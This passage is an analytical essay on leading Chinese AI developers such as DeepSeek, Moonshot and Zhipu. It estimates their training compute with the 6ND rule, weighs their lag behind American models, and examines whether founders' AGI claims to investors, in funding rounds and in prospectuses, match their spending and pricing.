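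If the lower estimate is right, self-iteration will help Chinese firms less than American ones, because they have fewer chips for testing the ideas their AI comes up with. Wu makes a similar argument in his notes on the leaked transcript. Liang told investors that researchers also learn less because the shortage limits how many experiments they can run, and he called the talent gap essentially a gap in computing.

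### The chances of a Chinese leader

At the AGI-Next panel, Li asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and nobody else gave a number. ChinaTalk translated Yao's answer as "quite high", and Geopolitechs translated it as "highly likely". Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, recalled how China had caught up in internet products such as WeChat. He was more optimistic about consumer AI than about AI for businesses. Tang acknowledged a gap in research but hoped that younger researchers would take more risks, especially if they had more time to innovate.

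Yao was optimistic because Chinese teams quickly reproduce a discovery and often improve on it, as they have in electric vehicles. He thought that to lead, China might also need its own lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), a stronger market for business software, and more people willing to try unproven ideas. He said people in China preferred safer problems, such as pretraining, to continual learning, where nobody knew whether an attempt would work.

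When Li asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao named OpenAI. So his optimism about China seems to depend on Chinese firms catching up after somebody else makes the discovery. Lin was more pessimistic because of the shortage of computing power.

If Liang is right that continual learning needs ideas much more than chips, Chinese firms have a better chance of finding a working method themselves. But a firm that found one would still need chips to train a large model with it. If DeepSeek published the method, as it usually does, American companies could use it too and might be able to scale it up faster.

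## How much computing the firms have put into their models

A firm that thinks AGI needs scale should train larger models as it gets more chips. This can be roughly checked with the 6ND rule, which estimates training compute from only the number of active parameters and training tokens.

For Kimi K2, *Kimi K2* gives 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

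The table applies the rule to two generations of each firm's main model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
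| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | unconfirmed | 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Step 3 (2025) | 321 billion | 38 billion | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Step 5 (2026) | 600 billion | 27 billion | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
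| Qwen 3.8 (2026) | 2.4 trillion | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

The V4-Pro figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the token counts for V3 and Qwen3 come from those models' technical reports. The lower estimate for K3 assumes Moonshot used as much text as it did for K2, and the upper estimate assumes it used as much as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro.

DeepSeek roughly tripled its pretraining computing between model generations, Zhipu increased its by about half, and Moonshot probably used three to seven times as much as before. All three increased their models' active parameters, which raises the amount of computing needed for training.

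In contrast, StepFun's Step 5 has almost twice as many parameters as Step 3 but uses 29% less computing per token, so StepFun would have had to train it on 41% more text to match Step 3's pretraining computing. Alibaba's flagship has ten times as many total parameters as Qwen3, but without the active count it's impossible to tell how much more computing it took. Alibaba cut the active parameters in a smaller model from early 2026, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (mentioned in Willison, 2026), whose name gives its 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters.

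At least three of the five firms have trained larger models when they could. FLOP counts don't show whether this brings them closer to AGI, because they measure the computing used to train a model, not what it can do. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3, but in DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. V3.2 is an updated V3.

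Comparing the two V4 models better shows the effect of extra computing, because DeepSeek trained both with nearly the same methods and amount of text. V4-Pro took 3.9 times as much computing as V4-Flash. The smaller V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given more time to work through them, but it did worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

### What the rule leaves out

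The rule covers only the pretraining run that produced the finished model. Reinforcement learning is the largest omission. Suppose K3 wrote 50,000 tokens in each of the 51.2 million virtual computers that *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* mentions. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes another six, so the total would be:

51.2 million × 50,000 × 8 × 104.2 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

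That would add 10% to 22% to the computing used to pretrain K3. With ten times as many tokens per virtual computer, reinforcement learning would take at least as much computing as pretraining.

The rule also leaves out failed runs, small experiments and models that a firm never releases. While training V4, for example, DeepSeek's engineers had repeated jumps in error and sometimes went back to an earlier saved version, discarding the work done since. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the listing documents of Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, to estimate that each company's total research computing cost more than twice as much as its final runs.

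Firms that follow others may need fewer experiments, because they can see which methods worked. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its spending to final training runs, but Zhipu didn't, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the question.

Generating training data probably adds less computing for now. A model of K2's size would need about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens, roughly 2% of the computing used to pretrain K2. The share becomes large only if the developer generates far more than it keeps. Yang Zhilin described a similar possibility in 2024, when he told Overseas Unicorn that by 2026 a company might use ten times as much computing to run models as to train them, with much of the output becoming training data.

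### Yang's forecast of 10²⁶ FLOP

In the same interview, Yang said the best models of early 2024 had taken 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He was "quite confident" that Moonshot could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP within a year.

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, five months after that year ended, and its training compute was still 33 times below 10²⁶ FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2's base model further to make K2.5, using 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images according to AgentWiki, a weak source. That would bring the total for both phases to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 17 times below the same mark.

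Even K3, in July 2026, probably used only a tenth to a fifth of the target of 10²⁶ FLOP. Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the target in pretraining. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to have made up the difference, because to do so K3 would have had to generate about two million tokens in each of its 51.2 million virtual computers.

Despite its size, K3 may have used no more pretraining computing than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calls K3 the first open model larger than GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. But SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that GPT-4 used about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI never confirmed those numbers, and the comparison depends on them.

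A lack of chips is the most obvious explanation for Yang's miss. DeepSeek reported that pretraining V3 took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. That works out to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip. At the same rate, a training run of 100 days would need:

- about 1,000 H800s for K2,
- about 34,000 H800s for a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

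Yang's interviewers estimated that OpenAI's largest clusters each had 30,000 H100s, a similar chip. So Yang was forecasting that a company about a year old would soon be able to fill a cluster at least as large as OpenAI's biggest.

Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, and its engineers designed the training to run on any multiple of 256 chips because their supply could change. By the time of K3, Moonshot's disclosures pointed to export-grade Nvidia chips and some from another, unnamed vendor, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The company then had to pause new subscriptions because it had too few chips to serve everyone.

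K2's efficient, sparse design also explains part of the gap. The model used only about 3% of its 1.04 trillion parameters on each token. If it had used all of them, training would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly Yang's target. Yang said in 2024 that if computing weren't a constraint, a trillion-parameter model without experts would be better than one with a few hundred billion parameters, so he probably saw the sparse design partly as a way to cope with scarce computing.

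Efficiency gains also made the miss matter less. If Muon's roughly twofold saving over AdamW and K3's 2.5-fold gain over K2 multiply, matching K3 with AdamW and the rest of K2's methods would take between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. By this generous estimate, Moonshot may have reached the equivalent of Yang's target about 17 months late. But Muon's saving was measured on much smaller models, and Yang's forecast was about actual FLOP.

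Yang's forecast was also wrong because he assumed that resources would "ultimately, be reasonably allocated", presumably to firms that could use them well. But the shortage of chips still looks like the main cause. If Moonshot had stopped at K2 because it didn't need more computing, it would have had little reason to triple the active parameters a year later.

### A twentieth of American computing

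In Wu's translation of the May 2026 investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng says that DeepSeek reached its results "with a twentieth of America's compute". He doesn't say whether he means one training run, one company's chips or the whole country's.

The ratio is plausible for a single training run. Liang guesses that the largest American models have 800 billion active parameters, 16 times as many as V4-Pro, so training them on the same amount of text would take 16 times as much computing. If American companies had also used 16 times as much text, the ratio would be more than 260, but they would have needed over 500 trillion tokens.

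A commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* separately used Anthropic's prices to estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Claude Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. Those are 13 and 27 times V4-Pro's figure, one below and one above Liang's twenty. But such estimates can be far off. Before Moonshot published K3's active parameter count of 104.2 billion, the same commenter guessed 65 billion, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion.

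Company spending also supports Liang's claim. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Anthropic must therefore have spent more than twenty times as much as the smaller spender of the two. The evidence is indirect, because DeepSeek isn't in the comparison and a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of computing in China and the United States, but a twentieth is still a reasonable order of magnitude.

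### How far behind the Chinese models are

Liang's figures for the lag are much less consistent. In a single remark he gave twelve months, then twelve to eighteen, then six to twelve, and summed this up as "two years behind". Soon afterwards he said it was one to two years. Some of the inconsistency may come from the transcript, but these can't all be estimates of the same thing.

Liang hoped that DeepSeek would eventually cut the lag to six months or even three. DeepSeek's V4 report already puts it at three to six months, but only on standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4-Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liang was probably thinking of the models' overall ability, where the gap is wider.

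Independent measurements mostly fall between the two. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, which is consistent with Liang's lower figures but not with his figure of two years. In April 2026 the American government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

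Axios thought K3 might have wiped out that lead, because K3 finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

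*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* reports that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put Moonshot's K3 six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. It also cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind. K3's later training was closer to the frontier, which the essay attributes partly to distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models.

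The lag also depends on the task. Before K3, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten the year before, but compared less favourably on longer tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), two copies of Kimi K2.6 played timed games of Risk against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi did slightly worse, although it had come out 10 to 13 months later. But release dates are a poor measure of progress in this game, since GPT-5.1 also beat newer OpenAI models.

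A lag of about seven months is shorter than a twentyfold difference in computing would suggest. Suppose American firms use four times as much computing each year and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective. Progress is then twelvefold a year. A firm with the newest methods but a twentieth of the computing would be behind by L years, where:

12^L = 20, so L ≈ 1.2

That is about 14 months. A seven-month lag would correspond to only about a fourfold difference in computing, which leaves a factor of nearly five to explain. Chinese firms may be more efficient, although in 2024 Liang thought they were less so. Distillation probably helps, and the benchmarks may overstate how well Chinese models do in practice. The growth rates are also assumptions. If progress were slower, the expected lag would be longer and the unexplained gap larger.

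Reaching Liang's goal would also achieve less if progress sped up. If American models start to improve twice as quickly while DeepSeek cuts its lag from twelve months to six, DeepSeek will remain just as far behind in ability.

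## What the firms tell investors and what they tell others

Liang Wenfeng gave his estimates of how far DeepSeek lags behind American companies to people who were about to invest in DeepSeek. A founder who needs billions for chips has a reason to overstate the company's prospects and to describe AGI as extremely valuable. But a founder who sincerely expects AGI needs the same chips, so the motive alone doesn't show that anyone is exaggerating.

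Some patterns in the words would be suspicious:

- The same person makes bigger claims to investors than to researchers or customers.
- A firm becomes more confident shortly before it raises money, and less so afterwards.
- A firm makes claims in speeches that it leaves out of legal documents, where false statements carry penalties.

These patterns can have innocent causes. Confidence often rises because a firm has just released a good model, and that is also the best time to raise money. The checks miss anyone who exaggerates to every audience all the time.

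### DeepSeek with and without investors

Liang's statements are the easiest of the founders' to compare, because he spoke at length while his hedge fund was funding DeepSeek and again while he was raising money.

| Subject | Interviews of 2023 and 2024 | Investor meeting, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI | AGI |
| Priority | Research before products | Research before products |
| Open source | DeepSeek would keep publishing its models | The same |
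| Main shortage | Chips, not money | Chips |
| Time to AGI | Perhaps two, five or ten years | No figure |
| Multimodality | Possibly a requirement for AGI | Something users want |
| Outside investment | No short-term plans (2024) | Raising the first round |

A month before the leaked transcript spread, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cited a source who said that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI at the meeting. According to the source, he told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent, and nothing else.

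Liang had tried this pitch before. In the 2023 interview, he told Waves that he had talked to venture capital firms, but that they wanted products and a quick exit, so a company that put research first would struggle to get their money. Three years later he made investors much the same pitch and had more offers than he wanted, probably because of R1's success.

He stopped giving a timeline for AGI and admitted that continual learning was unsolved. If he had been adjusting his claims to raise money, he would probably have made AGI sound closer.

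However, this modesty did him little harm. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), one investor offered a middleman 5 million yuan for an introduction to Liang and went to Hangzhou three times without meeting him. A state-backed fund that wanted to invest 3 billion yuan got only a company email address. With this much demand, Liang could be frank and still raise money, and his apparent indifference to it may even have attracted investors. He also has a practical reason to avoid giving dates, since most first-round investors can't sell until 2031 and would still be shareholders if a bold forecast failed.

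Liang did change his position on outside money. In 2024 he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. Huxiu attributes the reversal mainly to departing staff. Of nearly 300 authors named in the V4 report, ten had already left, and larger companies were offering high salaries to others. DeepSeek's employees held stock options that had no market price, and a funding round would set one. DeepSeek was also starting to build its own data centres, which High-Flyer could hardly pay for alone. Liang could want outside money for both reasons without having changed his mind about AGI.

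The planned stock-market listing is harder to reconcile with what Liang told investors. During the first round, he said he hadn't founded DeepSeek to list it. By mid-July the company was talking to accountants and banks about a listing, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). In September it hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), which cites Reuters. DeepSeek hopes to apply as early as the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. Liang's remark was only about why he founded the company, so he didn't break a promise, but investors could reasonably have expected a longer wait.

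The hurry may be due to guidance that the Shanghai exchange published on 17 June, which lets developers of large models list without profits or much revenue if their technology is strong enough. DoNews thinks the guidance fits DeepSeek perfectly. A company that talks about frontier research can now list more easily, which gives Liang's old message a new commercial use. But the exchange asks for a model that many people already use, along with figures on users and downloads and rankings in recognised tests, and does not ask for progress toward AGI.

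### The round that Liang paused

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round in July, within weeks of closing the first. It wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. Then the transcript spread online. According to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), the company told some would-be investors verbally that they wouldn't be signing agreements in the coming days as expected. This was partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments.

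Liang's anger at the leak is weak evidence that he is sincere about AGI. A founder who used AGI mainly to attract attention might have welcomed the publicity, but the leak also spread Liang's remarks about depending on Nvidia's chips and lagging behind the United States, which were awkward for a company with a state AI fund among its shareholders.

DeepSeek restarted the talks in early August, and according to Huxiu, some of the investors from July never heard about it. The target rose to 50 billion yuan and then 80 billion. The round closed on 22 October at about 100 billion yuan, and valued DeepSeek at 500 billion before the new money. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that this was nearly double the initial target. That is true of August's target, but the total was about ten times the minimum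 DeepSeek set in July. A week later, TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) gave a slightly higher total of 105.5 billion yuan, from nearly 30 investors.

The leak therefore delayed the round without making it smaller. It made public that Liang didn't know how to achieve continual learning, but investors still put in far more than he had first asked for. They may have wanted a share of AGI, or just a share of a company whose annualised revenue had doubled in three months to about $1 billion.

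TMTPost gives two reasons why DeepSeek raised so much. Nvidia chips had become more expensive in China, with the price of a server holding eight B300s rising from 15 million to about 19 million yuan. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI bubble burst. Liang can believe in AGI and still expect investors to lose interest before it arrives. If he does, he has reason to raise money while they are keen, which is also when he would gain most from exaggerating.

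### Yang's remark about stories

In a February 2024 interview with Overseas Unicorn, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said that how a company tells its story "depends on investors' mindsets". Quoted alone, this sounds like an admission that he talks about AGI for money.

In ChinaTalk's translation, Yang made the remark when asked whether AI companies in general should present themselves as pursuing AGI, as OpenAI does, or as building a hugely popular app, and whether the two stories conflicted. After his sentence about investors, he said the more important question for Moonshot was how the two goals related. He regarded each as a goal in itself, not a means to the other. He thought a popular product would also help with AGI, because its users would supply data for improving the model. He also thought a company that cared too little about its users might never achieve AGI.

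So Yang was describing how other people choose their stories and explaining why he didn't want to choose. Later the interviewers suggested that some investors couldn't tell whose technical vision was best. He replied that a vision is abstract and that Moonshot had to prove itself with models and products. He gave the example of Anthropic, which he said had raised much more money immediately after releasing Claude.

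The circumstances of the interview are more suspicious than the remark itself. Overseas Unicorn belongs to Shixiang, an investment firm whose founder, Li Guangmi, was one of the interviewers. The interview came out within days of the news that Moonshot had raised more than $1 billion. In it, Moonshot's founder confidently forecast a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, a target he missed by a wide margin. This fits the pattern of firms expressing more confidence around a funding round.

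But he also told these investors that full AGI would take tens of billions of dollars, many times what Moonshot was worth, and that the business would eventually have to fund further development itself. He may have been warning them, or preparing them for another request for money.

By 2026 Moonshot could talk to investors about revenue and a listing as well as AGI. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors in July that it might list in as little as half a year. Its annualised revenue had reached $300 million in June, and a new round valued it at more than $30 billion. At about 100 times revenue, that price only makes sense if investors expect extraordinary growth, though not necessarily AGI. Yang's public claims about AGI became less definite that year, although a founder might be expected to promise more as a listing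 approaches.

Moonshot's application to the Hong Kong exchange could provide a better test, but the company filed it confidentially, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), so there is no public prospectus yet to compare with the interviews. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Moonshot is also considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly because it needs cash. A second listing would require the company to describe its goals to regulators again.

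### Zhipu's prospectus

Zhipu published its prospectus in December 2025, shortly before it listed in Hong Kong. Directors who authorise a Hong Kong prospectus may have to compensate investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in it, and may also be prosecuted. Leaving out something important can also count as misleading. Companies therefore describe nearly everything that could go wrong, since investors have little basis for complaint about a risk they read about before buying.

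Zhipu's slogan is about machines that think like people, but the risk factors it gave investors are much more pessimistic. The company disclosed a net loss of about 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million, and warned that it might never become profitable. It also warned about American export controls, because the US government had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

But a company also publishes a prospectus to sell shares. Zhipu used a market study it commissioned from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan to present itself as China's largest independent developer of large language models by 2024 revenue. "Independent" here excludes Alibaba and other big technology companies. Zhipu also put its five levels of AGI in the prospectus, with machine emotions and consciousness at the top.

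Legal liability does little to restrain claims like these. A false revenue figure is easy to prove wrong, but Zhipu said only that it was "advancing towards" consciousness. Even if its machines never become conscious, an investor would struggle to show that this sentence was untrue when Zhipu wrote it. So Zhipu is much more cautious in the prospectus about money and chips, which courts can check, than about the distant future.

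Zhipu raised about HK$4.3 billion and planned to spend about 70% of the proceeds on research on general-purpose models. At its rate of research spending in the first half of 2025, that share would last roughly ten months. The rest was for the platform through which customers use the models, partnerships and investments, and general expenses. The allocation supports Zhipu's claim that it puts research first, but the company didn't set aside money for any particular level of AGI.

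Two days after the listing, Tang Jie told the AGI-Next summit that models still lacked adequate memory and continual learning, and that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening. Zhipu's leader was more candid in this speech to researchers than the company had been in a legal document, perhaps because the researchers would have noticed an exaggeration.

Zhipu's treatment of self-learning is the clearest sign of fundraising rhetoric at any of the five firms. In December 2024, Zhipu placed self-learning at the fourth level of its scale, which it was still trying to reach. In its prospectus a year later, it placed self-learning at the third level and gave one of its own agents as an example. Unless Zhipu was now using the word more narrowly, it had ranked itself higher on its own scale just before selling shares. After the listing, the route it described to shareholders left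 out emotions and consciousness.

Tang departed from this pattern in July 2026, when he announced another ambitious AGI programme although Zhipu was already public. Any support this gave the share price didn't last. According to Huxiu, the shares fell 84%, from a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June to a close of HK$484.80 on 20 October. TMTPost attributes the decline to the end of restrictions on share sales by early investors, which is unrelated to AGI.

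### StepFun and the phone industry

Yang's remark about investors' mindsets fits StepFun better than his own company. In 2024 Jiang Daxin presented StepFun's models as steps toward AGI. By the time of its two large funding rounds in 2026, the company was emphasising "AI + devices".

StepFun's new investors had good reason to like this. According to iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), they included the phone maker ZTE, the camera-chip company OmniVision, and Huaqin and Longcheer, which make phones for other brands. StepFun expected revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan in 2026, up from nearly 500 million the year before. iFeng reported in June that leading investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion for the listing.

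Huxiu describes the change as a shift from a technical route to a business that can pay for itself, and dates it to Yin Qi's arrival as chairman in January. StepFun therefore changed its main speaker and its audience at the same time, and Yin, who handles devices, would naturally talk about them more than Jiang did. StepFun's case also suggests that AGI isn't always the best story for raising money, since investors who make phones may be more interested in what a model can do on a phone.

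### Alibaba's speech and its share price

Investors' day-to-day reactions to Alibaba show in its share price rather than in funding rounds. On 24 September 2025, when Eddie Wu presented his roadmap to superintelligence, Alibaba's shares rose about 9% in Hong Kong, to their highest level in nearly four years, and about 8% in New York.

Investors had several reasons to buy Alibaba's shares that day besides its talk of ASI, so that talk may not be what added billions to the company's value. Alibaba released its Qwen3-Max model and announced a partnership with Nvidia and plans for new data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Wu also said the company would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had already planned for AI infrastructure over three years.

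Alibaba had first announced the 380 billion yuan plan on 24 February 2025. Its New York shares fell about 10% that day, probably because of a new White House policy on US-China investment. A one-day price change is therefore a poor measure of what investors think of any single announcement.

The timing of Wu's speech doesn't suggest a fundraising pitch either. Alibaba had already raised $3.2 billion earlier in September by selling convertible bonds, mostly to pay for cloud infrastructure.

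Wu has been less ambitious in writing than in speech. On the February 2025 earnings call, he named AGI as Alibaba's primary aim in AI. His statement in the written results published the same day covered faster cloud growth and further investment in cloud computing and e-commerce, but didn't mention AGI. The difference may just reflect the purpose of written results. American law protects listed companies' honest forecasts if they come with suitable warnings, so Wu could discuss AGI on the call without much legal risk.

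On later calls, Wu justified the spending mainly by citing customer demand. In November 2025 he told analysts that 380 billion yuan might be too little, because Alibaba couldn't add servers fast enough to keep up with orders. He gave his fullest account of superintelligence at the Apsara conference, where Alibaba tries to win over developers and companies that might rent its cloud. If the speech was marketing, it was probably meant for customers at least as much as for shareholders.

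### Do they mean it?

In the commentary *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), the writer Afra Wang describes an AGI "faith gap" in China, where people in technology constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. She had just spent five weeks visiting start-ups and innovation parks. One air conditioner sold as "DeepSeek AI" looked ordinary, and a "smart mirror" at a government-led accelerator only checked whether visitors had applied their sunscreen evenly. Wang thought companies used AI as a gimmick to qualify for policy support and funding. This is good evidence that companies in China make claims about AI with little behind them, but none of the products came from the five firms.

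Wang thought Wu's speech about superintelligence was significant because it broke with this habit. Wu rarely speaks in public, and large Chinese technology companies had avoided grand visions since 2020, when Jack Ma criticised regulators and the authorities stopped the listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant. But she also wrote that Wu was learning to play the part of a Silicon Valley prophet, so she was welcoming a new kind of ambition more than vouching for his beliefs.

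She also quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who noted that AGI isn't the stated reason for the changes in the government's "AI+" plan and that frontier AI gets fairly little attention in it. A firm that mainly wanted to please officials would therefore do better to talk about factories and hospitals than about AGI. Firms could still be using AGI to impress investors, customers or researchers they want to hire.

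The sceptics in TMTPost's report question DeepSeek's business more than its founder's beliefs. Some people in the industry think that DeepSeek, like many model developers, has no clear way to make money, and they worry that AI investment is circular. Tencent, for example, is one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors and also uses its models in its own products. When a company has several reasons to invest, investing doesn't show that it believes in AGI.

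The argument for sincerity is strongest for Liang. He has given the same goal since 2023, including to venture firms that didn't want to fund it, and he told investors in a private meeting about problems he couldn't solve. Zhipu's prospectus looks most like marketing, because in it the company claimed progress on self-learning that its co-founder played down a few weeks later. But Tang committed his laboratory to large models years before Zhipu had shares to sell, so he may well believe in the goal even if the prospectus exaggerated how close Zhipu was to it.

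## Whether spending, staffing and products match the stated goals

Liang Wenfeng could tell investors that DeepSeek wanted AGI without giving anything up, but neglecting its app after it had suddenly become hugely popular was a sacrifice. Sacrifices are usually better evidence of a company's goals than words, because someone who is only pretending has less reason to make them.

They can still mislead, since a firm that only wants a strong product also buys chips and hires researchers. The useful question is how much more likely a choice is if the firm expects AGI:

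ratio = P(choice | firm expects AGI) / P(choice | firm only wants a strong product)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of firms that expect AGI would buy all the chips they could, and so would 90% of firms that only want to sell a good model. Firms that expect AGI are then only about 1.06 times as likely to buy them, so the purchase is almost no evidence that a firm expects AGI. If 30% of the firms expecting AGI would neglect a very popular app, but only 5% of the others would, then firms that expect AGI are 6 times as likely to neglect one, which makes neglect much stronger evidence.

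### Who paid for DeepSeek, and on what terms

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Sinocism (2026) lists the main investors:

- Liang himself, 20 billion yuan
- Tencent, 10 billion
- the battery maker CATL, 5 billion
- NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital, 3 billion each
- the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund, 1 billion

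Some English translations give sums ten times too large. Large amounts in Chinese are written in 亿, a unit of a hundred million, so 500亿 is 50 billion, not 500 billion. A sum of 500 billion yuan couldn't be right anyway, because the investors valued the whole company at about 367.5 billion yuan before adding their money.

Liang put about $3 billion into the round. That was nearly a fifth of his wealth, which Bloomberg had estimated at $16.7 billion before the round, according to Fan and Li. The investment cost him less than it seems, because he was buying shares in a company he already controlled, and the money only really left his hands when DeepSeek spent it. The investment also kept him in charge, as Jiang notes, which a founder might want whether he was pursuing AGI or wealth.

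The other investors got little influence for their money. At that valuation, their 30 billion yuan bought only about 7% of DeepSeek, and most of them can't sell until 2031. kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* reports that they also had to promise not to poach DeepSeek's researchers or fund those researchers' startups. Both conditions need better confirmation, because the source is a commentator's blog.

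In the second round, investors put their money into a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Tencent and funds backed by CATL were the largest contributors, with about 9.6% of the money each, which works out to 1.7% of DeepSeek each. Under Chinese law, the general partner runs a limited partnership, and the other partners usually have little say in how it votes. Outside investors from both rounds together own roughly 23% of the company.

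These terms make it harder for investors to push DeepSeek toward quick products. But they don't oblige Liang to spend the money on AGI, and they also leave him free to change his mind.

### Why chips are weak evidence

Liang told investors that he would ideally spend the whole first funding round on chips within six months. According to kuber.studio, he argued that money in the bank earns 2% a year, while a chip earns back its price in ten months, a financial argument that would be just as persuasive to a founder with no interest in AGI.

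The argument holds only while customers want what the extra chips produce. In the same meeting, 李 and 温 report, Liang said that business demand for today's AI was limited and that demand, not computing, would eventually limit revenue. After that, more chips wouldn't pay for themselves in ten months, and he would have to justify them by their use in research.

He had research on a very large scale in mind. He said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which even the full 50 billion yuan wouldn't cover. This is plausible, since a server with eight of the similar B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in October, so 50,000 chips would cost roughly 119 billion yuan.

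DeepSeek has raised about $23 billion in the two rounds, around 23 times its annualised revenue in October. According to Huxiu's summary, Liang had told investors that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. DeepSeek had reached about that level when the second round closed, so it didn't need the money to keep operating. The size of the rounds shows that Liang wants to build something much larger, which could be AGI or a much bigger business selling models.

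Liang's purchases from Huawei are harder to explain by short-term profit. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek bought them mainly to support Chinese hardware. Liang thought four of them matched one of Nvidia's best chips, and that they were two years behind. But he also expects export controls to leave Chinese companies with little choice, and DeepSeek has political reasons to buy from Huawei because a state fund is one of its shareholders.

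### DeepSeek's prices

Liang sets prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months. A fully used server would therefore bring in about six times its cost over a five-year life, before paying for electricity, staff and research. When an investor objected that this was too profitable, Liang agreed there was room to cut prices.

He said that doubling prices would hardly reduce use, so DeepSeek could nearly double its revenue but chooses not to. He also said that employees cheered in the company's group chat after DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been. If use barely changed, as his reasoning implies, DeepSeek gave up almost three quarters of that model's revenue.

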